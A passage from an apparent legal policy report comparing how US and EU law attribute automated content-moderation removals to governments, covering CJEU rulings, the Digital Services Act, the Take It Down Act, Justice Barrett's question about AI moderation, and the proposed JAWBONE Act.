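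Three years earlier, the same court had considered how far a judge may order a platform to search for illegal posts. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then the leader of Austria's Green Party, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf" who belonged to a "fascist party". Austrian courts found this defamatory and held that Facebook had to stop such posts from reappearing. Austria's supreme court asked the CJEU whether such an order was compatible with the e-Commerce Directive, which forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor users' posts.

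In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the CJEU allowed orders to remove identical posts and "equivalent" ones, meaning posts with essentially the same message in slightly different words. The order must specify what to look for, and any difference in wording must be small enough that the platform does not have to assess the post itself. The platform may therefore use automated search tools, according to the court's press release (CJEU, 2019).

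Removals are easy to attribute to the court here because a judge has declared the content illegal and ordered it taken down. In *O'Handley*, the Ninth Circuit treated a removal as Twitter's own partly because Twitter's staff had applied their own judgment to a post that California had reported. An Austrian order is valid only if it does not require such judgment, so a removal that follows it exactly is clearly attributable to the court.

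Keller objects that the ruling makes mistakes harder to prevent. If a court cannot require an independent assessment, it seemingly cannot require employees to check the filter's results either. A filter for the phrase "corrupt oaf" would also remove news reports about the case and jokes between friends. She calculates that a filter that is wrong 0.1% of the time would make 720,000 mistakes a day if users posted half a million comments a minute. One of the Austrian courts had suggested blocking the insults only when they appeared with a picture of Glawischnig-Piesczek. That would reduce mistakes but require facial recognition of everyone in users' photos.

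Her concern about human review now seems a little overstated. The ruling does not stop platforms from having staff check the matches voluntarily, and in *Poland* the same court relied on human review of users' complaints. But users can complain only after the filter has removed the post. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, some people welcomed the 2019 ruling because it did not require platforms to monitor everything. That is true only in that the platform knows what to look for. It still has to scan everyone's posts to find every copy of the insult.

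### One hour to remove terrorist content

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) allows a national authority, which need not be a court, to order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour, but it explicitly does not require companies to use AI. The order must give the exact web address and explain why the content is terrorist. Except in emergencies, an authority sending a platform its first order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand.

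The deadline alone doesn't require a filter, since an employee on night duty can delete a post at a known address. The company doesn't have to decide whether the post is terrorist content, because the authority has already decided that. A small company that can't afford a night shift might automate its response, but the software would only carry out the authority's decision.

Another part of the regulation creates the pressure to filter. If an authority finds that a platform is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after it receives two final removal orders in a year, the platform must take measures that effectively reduce the problem, such as adding staff, improving reporting tools for users or using technical means to find content. The authority can demand further measures if the first ones are inadequate, but it cannot require automated tools. A platform that uses them must provide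 safeguards, particularly human oversight.

After *Poland*, this disclaimer shouldn't settle who is responsible. If a large platform could reduce its exposure enough only by filtering, a user could argue that the filtering followed directly from the law. That argument would be weaker than Poland's, because the regulation lists alternatives and a platform with a modest number of uploads might be able to manage with staff and user reports.

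The regulation's provisions on remedies matter more to a user in practice. A user whose post is taken down under a removal order has an express right to challenge the order in court. When an authority finds a platform exposed and the platform then adopts a filter, the regulation expressly lets the platform challenge the authority's decision, but the only remedy it expressly gives the user is a complaint to the platform. The preamble promises everyone a remedy against any measure that affects their rights, so a national court might allow more. The user's remedy becomes less clear as it gets harder to tell whether the government or the company caused a removal.

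Authorities may also continue to send "referrals", which ask a platform to check content against its own terms. The preamble leaves the final decision on these to the platform, much as American courts do with officials' flags. An authority that wants to avoid a lawsuit could therefore send a referral instead of an order. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, concluded from expert interviews that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. If a platform makes most removals under its own terms, it will be hard to tell how much of that imbalance comes from the authorities.

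### Challenging a law in the United States

An American court can consider a challenge to a law without first finding that a platform is a state actor, because passing and enforcing a law are the government's own acts. The dispute is therefore about whether the law is constitutional.

The Supreme Court dealt with this kind of private censorship long before automated filters, in *Smith v. California* (1959). A bookseller had been convicted under a Los Angeles ordinance that punished keeping an obscene book for sale, even if the seller did not know what was in it. The Court struck the ordinance down because a careful seller would have stocked only books he had inspected, and the public would have lost access to lawful books too. It wrote that such censorship was "hardly less virulent for being privately administered", and it did not have to treat the bookseller as part of the government to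 reach that conclusion. The reasoning resembles that in *Poland*, except that a platform with an automated filter can inspect everything, although scanning a post doesn't establish whether it is legal.

The company facing the penalty is usually the one that sues. In July 2026, for example, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images from ordinary photographs. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the technology but considers the law far too broad.

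A user can also challenge a law, but must still show that the removal of their post is traceable to it. That should be easier than in *Murthy*, because a court can infer how companies will respond to a large penalty, much as the Supreme Court inferred how households would respond to the census question. But if the platform already banned the same content, it might have removed the post anyway. The user would then need evidence of what the law changed, such as a lower threshold for removal or a reviewer who no longer has time to read the post.

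Getting an entire law struck down in advance is also difficult. *Moody* requires a court to consider how the law applies to every kind of service it covers, then weigh the unconstitutional applications against the rest. The Court's example, given in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that a rule might restrict editorial choices in Facebook's News Feed but not in its direct messages. A challenge limited to one platform or one kind of post avoids most of this analysis.

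### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires platforms that host users' content to let people request removal, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Within 48 hours of a valid request, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows about, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026).

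This duty is narrower than the one in the EU copyright directive, because a platform has to look for intimate images only after someone complains. Once it receives a request, it can find identical copies by matching hash values, without a model that judges what a picture shows. Forty-eight hours is also enough for a person to look at an image if the platform doesn't get too many requests.

Deciding whether a request is valid can be difficult. The picture may show an adult who agreed to its publication, or the request may come from someone trying to suppress an embarrassing news photograph. A platform that wrongly refuses faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that one complaint is enough to prove a violation if it shows that the person made a valid request and the image is still online.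 By contrast, the Act protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and doesn't require the platform to offer the uploader an appeal.

The earlier threshold calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $10 in goodwill, and the FTC would penalize only one wrongful refusal in 50. The expected penalty for a wrongful refusal is then about $1,060, so the platform saves money by granting any request that has more than about a 1% chance of being valid. The $10 and the one in 50 are invented, but the result would be similar under most plausible assumptions. Companies also care about their reputations, and some will investigate doubtful requests, though software that grants every properly completed request would be cheaper.

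The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC opened a website for complaints, and Newsroom America (2026) reported the next day that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC said in its business guidance, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), that it was monitoring compliance and investigating violations. On September 23 it was still asking the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline. These steps pressure platforms to remove images, but the complaint site does not collect reports of wrongful removals.

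A challenge to the whole Act would be difficult under *Moody*, because the government has a very strong interest in restricting many of the images that will be removed. A photographer whose consensual nude portraits were repeatedly removed would have a better case against the Act's application to that work. The photographer could argue that Congress could have protected victims just as well while requiring platforms to offer an appeal or penalize people who submit false requests. The EU court upheld Article 17 largely because of safeguards like these. American courts do not apply the Charter's proportionality test, but they do ask whether a law that restricts speech because of its content is broader than necessary.

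### Justice Barrett's question about AI moderation

Platforms that challenge such laws rely on their own right to choose what they publish. That right may be weaker if a company lets an AI model do most of the choosing, a possibility Justice Barrett raised in her separate opinion in *Moody*.

Her example was a platform that lets a large language model decide which posts are "hateful". In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, she asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made an expressive choice in that case. She did not answer, but suggested that the technology might weaken the connection between a removal and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

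Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch expressed similar doubts, according to EPIC, so four of the nine justices have raised the issue. The majority opinion included a related reservation about algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, and lower courts have begun to use it. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, reports that judges cited it in allowing lawsuits by the District of Columbia against Meta and by New York against TikTok to continue. But an algorithm that shows people more of what they click on differs from a model that enforces a rule against hateful posts, because the rule at least reflects something the company wants to exclude.

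One scholarly argument for less protection comes from West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, whom Brown quotes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that moderation is expressive because a company removes content to convey the values in its guidelines, while a recommendation algorithm only predicts what users will like. This distinction does not settle Barrett's example, because the company has a guideline, but the guideline is one word and the model has to predict what it covers.

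Brown replies that prediction can be expressive too, depending on what the company is trying to predict and why. A chief executive might choose an algorithm that promotes posts liked by people who usually disagree with each other, because she thinks less polarization is good for democracy. Brown considers this as expressive as a ban on hate speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology think tank TechFreedom, argues more broadly that AI outputs are obviously expressive, and compares doubts about them to past panics over new media. Barthold, in the TechFreedom podcast *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, calls Barrett's opinion "wholly wrong".

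Brown's argument is more useful for moderation. TechFreedom mainly defends the words that chatbots produce, but a deletion contains no words, so any message has to come from the choice to exclude. A newspaper owner who tells an editor to reject hateful letters has surely made such a choice, even though the editor decides what counts as hateful. The editor, however, is a person with views, and the model may not be. But a company can make many of the decisions itself by writing detailed definitions, testing the model on borderline posts and correcting its mistakes. A company that does this has a strong claim that the removals express its policy, much stronger than that of a company that typed one word and never looked at the results.

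In the NEH case, Judge McMahon was deciding who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers, and she treated them as the government's own after officials had adopted them. A company could argue that adopting a model's removals likewise makes them the company's own speech. But a company could be responsible for the removals without having expressed anything through them, just as a factory is responsible for its smoke.

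### What a "no" would change

If courts answered no to Barrett's question, companies would lose some of their protection against regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that forcing a company to carry someone else's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the company is engaged in its own expressive activity. Suppose Texas required platforms to restore any lawful post that an AI model had removed without a human decision. Mei argues that such a law is presumptively unconstitutional as long as moderation counts as editorial judgment. If it didn't count, a platform that had left everything to the model would lose its best objection. The platform might regain protection by writing a more detailed policy or having staff review the removals, so such a ruling could lead companies to involve more people in moderation.

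A company that claims all of its model's decisions as its own expression may also be held responsible for more of the results. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and therefore held that Section 230 did not shield them from a lawsuit over a child's death.

Even if a company had no speech rights, the government could not freely order removals, because users have speech rights. A law requiring an AI model to delete criticism of the governor would violate the users' rights.

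Even if an AI removal expresses no view, that would not make it the government's act. The decisions to move patients in *Blum* expressed no view either, and they were still private. Users would benefit from the weaker protection the platform would then have only if a legislature passed a law giving them new rights. If the legislature instead required platforms to delete a category of posts, the removals would follow from its law, as the copyright filters did in *Poland*, and users could challenge the law itself.

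## How the EU Digital Services Act divides responsibility

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms owe duties directly to the people whose posts they restrict, so a European user can contest a removal without proving anything about the government. The DSA also places duties on public bodies that order, report or supervise removals. By contrast, an American bringing a free speech claim against a platform must first show that the platform acted as the government.

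The text of the Act that the Council of the European Union published in 2022 places the heaviest obligations on "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify. According to Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*, it added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they should apply to ChatGPT from around the end of 2026.

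### Orders and reports from public bodies

An authority can order a platform to remove a particular post if an EU or national law other than the DSA gives it that power. Under Article 9 of the DSA, the order must identify the authority, name the law that the post breaks, explain why, give the post's location and describe how the platform and the user can challenge the order. The platform must then tell the user about it. The decision is easy to attribute because a public body has declared the post illegal and identified itself in the order.

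A public body can also report a post without issuing an order. Anyone may send a platform a notice that a post is illegal, and Article 22 requires platforms to prioritize notices from trusted flaggers. These are organizations that a national regulator has certified for their expertise in some kind of illegal content. They can be charities or industry associations, but the preamble also names police internet referral units and Europol, the EU's police agency. Article 22 requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments.

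The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that flaggers only notify platforms and the platform alone is responsible for what it does next. The Ninth Circuit took much the same view of California's report to Twitter in *O'Handley*. But unlike California's report, a DSA notice can affect the platform's liability. Platforms are normally not liable for illegal posts they don't know about. Under Article 16, a notice gives the platform that knowledge if a careful company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the post is illegal. A platform that then leaves the post up can lose its protection from liability. In the United States, Section 230 would usually protect it either way.

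Notices are supposed to concern illegal content, but the preamble lets platforms use the same priority channel for posts that only break their own terms. A police unit's report can therefore lead to the removal of a lawful post. Officials have sometimes blurred this distinction. When Germany certified its first trusted flagger in October 2024, the head of its regulator said that platforms could now quickly remove illegal content, hate and "fake news", although false news is often legal. He later said he meant only illegal content.

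Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, examines such concerns about freedom of expression and recommends changes to how the EU puts the article into practice. As safeguards, the article already requires trusted flaggers to publish yearly figures on their notices and how platforms responded, and a regulator must suspend a flagger while it investigates repeated inaccurate notices. Certification comes with no public funding. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study based on interviews with seven trusted flagger organizations, takes its title from that problem. An organization that relies on a government grant for this work may be less willing to disagree with the government about what is illegal.

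### Risk supervision, codes and crises

Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, as well as negative effects on elections, public debate, public health and children, which lawful posts can also cause. Damage to freedom of expression is also listed, so platforms must address the risk of removing too much. Only the Commission enforces these articles, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

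Platforms can reduce a risk by changing their terms, their moderation or their algorithms. This gives officials a way to influence a classifier without mentioning a specific post. Suppose Commission staff tell a platform that its response to vaccine misinformation looks inadequate, and the platform lowers the classifier's threshold for removing posts. Each additional removal then counts as enforcement of the platform's own terms, so the user has no Commission decision to challenge.

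Article 45 encourages platforms to join voluntary codes of conduct. Platforms may decline, but under the preamble the Commission can count an unexplained refusal of its invitation against a platform when deciding whether it has broken the law. Independent auditors also check each year whether very large platforms have kept their commitments under the codes. The EU's code on disinformation became a code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025. When Twitter left that code in May 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote that Twitter could run but couldn't hide. An American court applying *Vullo* would probably treat a similar remark by a regulator as evidence of coercion.

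The crisis mechanism in Article 36 is more formal. If there is a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require very large platforms to reduce their contribution to it for up to three months, extendable by another three. The Commission needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, and must publish its decision, which gives a court something to review. The platform chooses the measures, but after *Poland v Parliament* that choice would not necessarily make the resulting removals private acts.

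### What the platform owes the speaker

Article 14(4) is the closest the DSA comes to imposing a free speech duty on a private company. A platform that enforces its terms must act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights under the Charter. The duty mainly concerns how a platform applies its rules, so a platform can still ban a category of lawful posts. A user whose post the terms prohibit would have a weak argument, but a doctor would have a good one if a filter removed a post that quoted a false claim in order to refute it.

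Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a post to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, the legal or contractual ground and how to appeal. It must disclose whether software found the post and what part software played in the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on how institutions document their decisions, calls this statement the most developed existing record of its kind for individual decisions and notes that platforms differ greatly in what they submit to the public database.

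The statement is much less useful for tracing a removal to an official. It need not include the post's score, the threshold or the model version, which the user would need to test whether a changed threshold caused the removal. The platform must say, where relevant, that it acted on a notice, but it names the sender only where "strictly necessary", as in a copyright complaint. A user may therefore learn that somebody complained but not that it was a health agency. If the agency emailed the platform outside the official notice system, the statement might describe the removal as the platform's own initiative.

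Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. These reports could reveal a lowered threshold, depending on how the platform calculates its error rate. In the earlier invented example of a million posts, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the share of removals that are mistakes from 5% to 29%. If the platform instead divides all its wrong decisions, including missed violations, by the million posts, the error rate rises only from 0.46% to 0.5%. Article 15 does not specify which rate to use, although it lets the Commission prescribe templates for the reports.

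The platform's first decision can be fully automatic. But if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Having people review complaints is much more practical than having them check every post. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 250,000 a day. About 500 reviewers could handle that daily number at a minute per complaint, though difficult cases would take longer.

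### How often users win

Platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of those decisions, or 39%. That is higher than the 30% for roughly the DSA's first two years, but a few companies dominate the total and the platforms supplied the figures themselves. The figures show that the complaint system corrects many mistakes, but not how many of the original decisions followed a report from an official.

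A user can also take the dispute, usually for free, to an outside body certified by a national regulator. Platforms must cooperate in good faith, but they do not have to follow the body's decisions. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions it made between April 2025 and March 2026. Users won about 88% of them, but mostly by default, because in 72% of cases the platform never supplied the content. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. For removed posts the figure was 52%, based on fewer than 600 cases.

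Users who win a dispute may still not get their post back. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had recommended almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.) Even a successful case can take months. In December 2025, a Czech photographer asked Appeals Centre Europe to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred in line with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

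Appeals Centre Europe compares each removal with the platform's own policies and does not accept disputes about illegal content. If a police unit wrongly reports a post as illegal and the platform removes it as illegal, the centre therefore cannot correct the mistake. It also does not help a user whose complaint is that an official persuaded the platform to adopt the policy used to remove the post.

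A court can give the user a binding judgment. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account X had made harder to find. X's software had mistakenly linked a post about the EU's proposed law on child abuse images to such images. The court found that X had broken its contract and had failed to give proper reasons under the DSA. Mekić did not have to show that any official had been involved. Article 54 also lets users seek compensation from a platform for losses caused by its breach of the DSA, but it does not create a claim against an agency that prompted a removal.

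### The Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights

A claim against a public body usually has to be based on law other than the Digital Services Act, such as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission and also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. EU courts can annul a Commission decision, while national courts hear challenges to orders from national authorities.

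EU countries must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so a user cannot sue the Commission in Strasbourg. If a country's health agency reported a user's post, the user could bring a case there against that country, normally after trying its own courts.

The Convention goes further than the First Amendment because it can require a state to protect speech from private interference. In *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey* (2000), the Strasbourg court found that Turkey had failed to protect a newspaper whose journalists and distributors had suffered violent attacks. The duty can also apply to an ordinary contract. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008), a landlord evicted a family for refusing to take down a satellite dish that they used to watch television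 in Arabic and Farsi. The court held Sweden responsible because Swedish judges had upheld the eviction.

This duty has limits. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping center stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there. The court found no violation because the campaigners could still reach people in other ways. It did not rule out that a state might have to step in if private owners prevented any effective exercise of free speech. By that standard, a single deleted post will rarely oblige a state to act, though a permanent ban from a dominant platform would be a stronger case for intervention. The DSA's rights to reasons and to an appeal probably give users more than the Convention alone would.

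### Influence that leaves no order to challenge

These rights are hard to use against informal influence. EU courts can annul only acts that have binding legal effects, which emails and voluntary guidelines normally lack. A user can instead seek damages from the EU for unlawful conduct, even if informal, but must prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law and a direct causal link to the loss. Proving that link would often be as difficult as proving causation in *Murthy*.

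Older cases show that European law can go further. In 1982 the EU's highest court held Ireland responsible for a "Buy Irish" advertising campaign by a nominally private company, because the government appointed the company's managers and paid most of its costs. The campaign did not order anyone to do anything, but the court held that it could influence traders and shoppers. In 2002 Germany's constitutional court held that the federal government had violated a religious movement's rights merely by publicly calling it "destructive" and "pseudo-religious". Neither case concerned a platform, but both suggest that a European court could find a violation without finding a threat.

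Critics of the DSA think the informal influence is already extensive. The best-known example is a letter Breton sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk that X was under investigation and warned that the EU would use its full powers if illegal content spread. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president. The letter is evidence that Breton tried to pressure X, but X went ahead with the interview.

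The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a report by the Republican majority's staff, argues that the DSA compels censorship around the world. It draws on documents subpoenaed from technology companies. The committee released a second report in February 2026. The announcement of that report, *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), alleges that the Commission pressured platforms in more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 and succeeded in changing their global moderation rules. The global effect is plausible because a platform that uses the same terms everywhere may change what Americans can post to satisfy a European regulator.

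Some European scholars share part of this concern but do not accept the committee's description of the law. Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argues that the Commission may use the risk rules to demand content-neutral changes, such as better tools for users, but not to ban lawful speech. In his view, only a legislature can decide what is illegal. This limit is sensible but harder to apply to a classifier than to a written rule. A demand for "more effective" moderation is neutral on its face, but a platform may meet it by lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging posts on one subject.

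The committee's Democrats reply in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the law requires companies to remove illegal content, much as American laws do for child abuse images and copyrighted material. This answers the claim that the DSA is simply a censorship law, but it doesn't address risks from lawful posts. The Commission rejects the accusation that it interfered in elections. A fact-check by the French broadcaster TF1 Info, as summarized in Particle News' *House Judiciary report says EU’s DSA reaches beyond Europe*, found that the second report had confused the Commission's voluntary guidelines with legal obligations. The distinction is real, but companies have good reason to take the guidelines seriously because the Commission can fine them 6% of their turnover.

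One incident in the dispute resembles *O'Handley*. According to Particle News, a Commission email flagged 63 TikTok accounts in Slovakia, and TikTok banned 19 of them after checking them against its hate speech rules. TikTok evidently did not obey automatically, since it left the other 44 alone. But without the email, it might not have reviewed the 19 accounts when it did. Any owner who wanted to challenge a ban would have had no Commission order to appeal.

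The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which defends the DSA, states that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal. This is good evidence that direct legal demands account for few removals. It doesn't show whether officials influenced the terms, because a platform that rewrites a rule to satisfy the Commission will still report the resulting removals as enforcement of its own terms.

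### Enforcement and court rulings in 2025 and 2026

The Commission's formal decisions offer little support for the claim that it punishes companies for leaving up lawful opinions. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading users with blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. X is challenging the fine, and in September 2026 the United States asked to join the case on X's side, as BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reported. The outcome could clarify the Commission's powers, but the case is about transparency rather than a refusal to remove posts.

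The Commission has also used its powers to help users contest removals. On November 30, 2026, it legally bound Meta to its promises to simplify reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

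Three days later, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission faulted Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of these ads, and said the company should verify advertisers and share early warnings with banks. These demands show how specific risk supervision can become. If Meta responds with a stricter classifier that also blocks honest advertisers, those advertisers could argue under *Poland* that the blocking followed directly from the Commission's demands. Their argument would be stronger after a final decision, since Meta can still contest the preliminary finding.

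This record weakens the committee's broadest claims, but it can't rule out informal pressure. A company that gives in during a private meeting never receives a fine, so the absence of fines over lawful posts could reflect either restraint by the Commission or quiet compliance by companies.

The courts have not resolved this question either. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's argument that the duties for very large platforms violated the Charter, including its protection of expression. That case involved a marketplace and did not concern officials who press platforms to remove political posts. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to that issue in *Google LLC v. Russia* (2025). Russia had penalized Google for leaving up YouTube videos, including criticism of the government and of the war in Ukraine, and for refusing to restore a pro-government broadcaster's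 channel. The court held that both kinds of penalty violated freedom of expression. The ruling gives a platform a strong claim if a state punishes it for hosting lawful speech, but a company that gives in before any penalty is unlikely to sue.

### One flagged post in both systems

Suppose a national health agency reports a post to a platform, and the post accurately describes a rare side effect of a vaccine. The post is legal, and the platform's terms prohibit only false claims about vaccines. The platform's software raises the score of any post the agency reports, and the classifier removes this one as misinformation. The agency has not threatened the platform.

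| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the speaker can challenge | The official. The platform only if it became a state actor. | The platform, through its complaint system, a dispute body, a regulator or a court. The agency, in a national court where national law allows it. |
| What the speaker must prove against the platform | Joint action or another ground for treating the platform as the government. | That the post did not break the terms, or that the platform enforced them carelessly or gave inadequate reasons. The agency's role does not have to be proved. |
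| What the speaker must prove against the agency | That the agency coerced the platform, and that this led to the removal. The claim fails here because there was no threat. | That the report unlawfully interfered with expression and led to the removal. A threat may not be necessary, but the law is unsettled. |
| What information is available | What the platform volunteers, and its internal records if the lawsuit gets far enough for a subpoena. | A statement of reasons that discloses the use of software and, where relevant, that a notice led to the removal. It usually omits the agency's name, the score and the threshold. |
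| Remedy | Probably none. If there had been a threat, a court could forbid more of them, and a state or local official might owe damages. | The platform or a court can restore the post, and a dispute body can recommend it. The platform may owe compensation. Remedies against the agency depend on national law. |

In both systems the speaker can also request the agency's records under freedom of information laws, but has to suspect the agency first.

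The European speaker should win this dispute because the platform misapplied its own rule. If the terms had prohibited any post that discourages vaccination, even a true one, the platform could argue that it applied them correctly. The speaker could still argue that enforcing the ban was disproportionate under Article 14(4), but that case would be much weaker, even if the agency had persuaded the platform to adopt the ban.

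## Proposed rules for deciding when an AI-mediated decision is the government's

In both the United States and Europe, officials are hardest to hold responsible when they get a platform to change its rules without ordering or openly threatening it. Legislators, scholars and international bodies have proposed rules that might cover these cases. Some would restrict what officials may do, some would treat more private conduct as the government's, and others would create records that help users prove what happened.

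Four situations help test these rules. An official asks a chatbot which grants to end, as in the NEH case. An agency pays for a tool that rates news outlets, and private companies choose to use it, much as the plaintiffs alleged in *Daily Wire*. An attorney general publicly demands that a company remove an app, and the company removes it. Finally, an official phones a platform and, without making a threat, asks it to "do more" about false health claims. The platform then quietly lowers its classifier's removal threshold.

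### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4749. As introduced, the bill would make it unlawful for a federal agency, officer or employee to "coerce or attempt to coerce" a broadcaster, an online service or an AI provider into taking a "content action". A plaintiff would not have to prove what the official privately intended if a reasonable person would understand the purpose to be to bring about such an action.

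The bill defines coercion as taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one or implying that one is possible. It lists eight factors for courts to consider, three of them from *Vullo*. Courts would also consider whether the message was private, whether the official said it had no legal force, whether it offered useful facts or help in obeying the law, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies. The list omits one *Vullo* factor, whether the company perceived a threat, which is probably wise. *The JAWBONE Act* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the bill, points out that companies are reluctant to accuse the government and tend to say they acted independently.

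For a platform, content actions include removing or labeling a post, changing how a recommendation system presents it and altering a moderation policy. A threat meant to make a platform lower its moderation threshold would therefore count, even if the official named no post. For an AI provider, content actions include adding, altering or removing information that the system generates. But the bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so if a court decided that a chatbot's answers are not speech, the bill might not protect them.

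Under the bill, anyone "aggrieved by a violation," including the threatened company and the user whose post it removed, can sue the agency or the official. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. This wording would help the doctor whose post a coerced filter deletes by mistake. Under *Vullo*, the official must have meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's own speech, whereas the bill requires only that the official was trying to bring about some content action.

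Plaintiffs could win compensation, legal costs and an injunction, but not punitive damages. These remedies would fill the largest gap in current law, because a speaker harmed by a federal official who has since left office now has almost no remedy. The bill removes only the defense that the official believed the speech was unprotected, and doesn't expressly abolish qualified immunity. A speaker could avoid that immunity by suing the agency, because it protects only individuals.

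The bill sets no special standard of proof, so plaintiffs would presumably have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, as in other civil cases. If the government asks the court to dismiss the case, the judge may allow 30 days of limited evidence gathering, extendable by another 30. That might be enough time to obtain an agency's emails, but it is very little time to get an old classifier and a post's score from a platform that isn't a party to the lawsuit. In *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning*, Masnick (2026) mostly likes the bill but expects this provision to help people with baseless claims, and notes that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost despite extensive evidence gathering. But those plaintiffs were unusual in getting so much evidence before a court ruled on their standing.

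### What Congress can't change about standing

Supporters of the JAWBONE Act emphasize that a plaintiff could win even if the company ignored the government's threat. Calvert calls this feature important (*The JAWBONE Act*, 2026). Cruz said the bill would give standing to people who believe the government harmed their speech (Roll Call, *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel*, 2026).

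Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't remove the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that people whose files the bureau had not sent to anyone could not sue for damages over the false marking, even if the marking violated a federal statute. A user whose post stayed up after a failed threat would be in much the same position. The bill's ban on attempts would therefore mainly help companies, which can point to the cost of dealing with the threat.

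A user whose post was removed would still have to trace the removal to the official. The bill makes that easier by allowing early access to evidence and by letting the user seek compensation for past harm without having to predict future threats. The bill doesn't change the probabilities in the threshold example.

### Exceptions, objections and the committee vote

The bill exempts official actions taken under a lawful investigation or to enforce the law, but only if they don't violate the First Amendment, so courts would still have to decide the constitutional question in many cases. The government must prove that an exception applies.

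The removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement, shows how the bill would work. EFF represents the app's creator, Joshua Aaron. Officials began threatening to investigate and prosecute him in June 2025, and that October the attorney general demanded that Apple remove the app, which it did. Aaron would have a good claim under the bill if the demand implied harm to Apple. The Justice Department could reply that it was enforcing the law, but it would have to prove this and also prove that there was no First Amendment violation. Compensation might be small because the app was free, so the right to recover legal costs could matter more.

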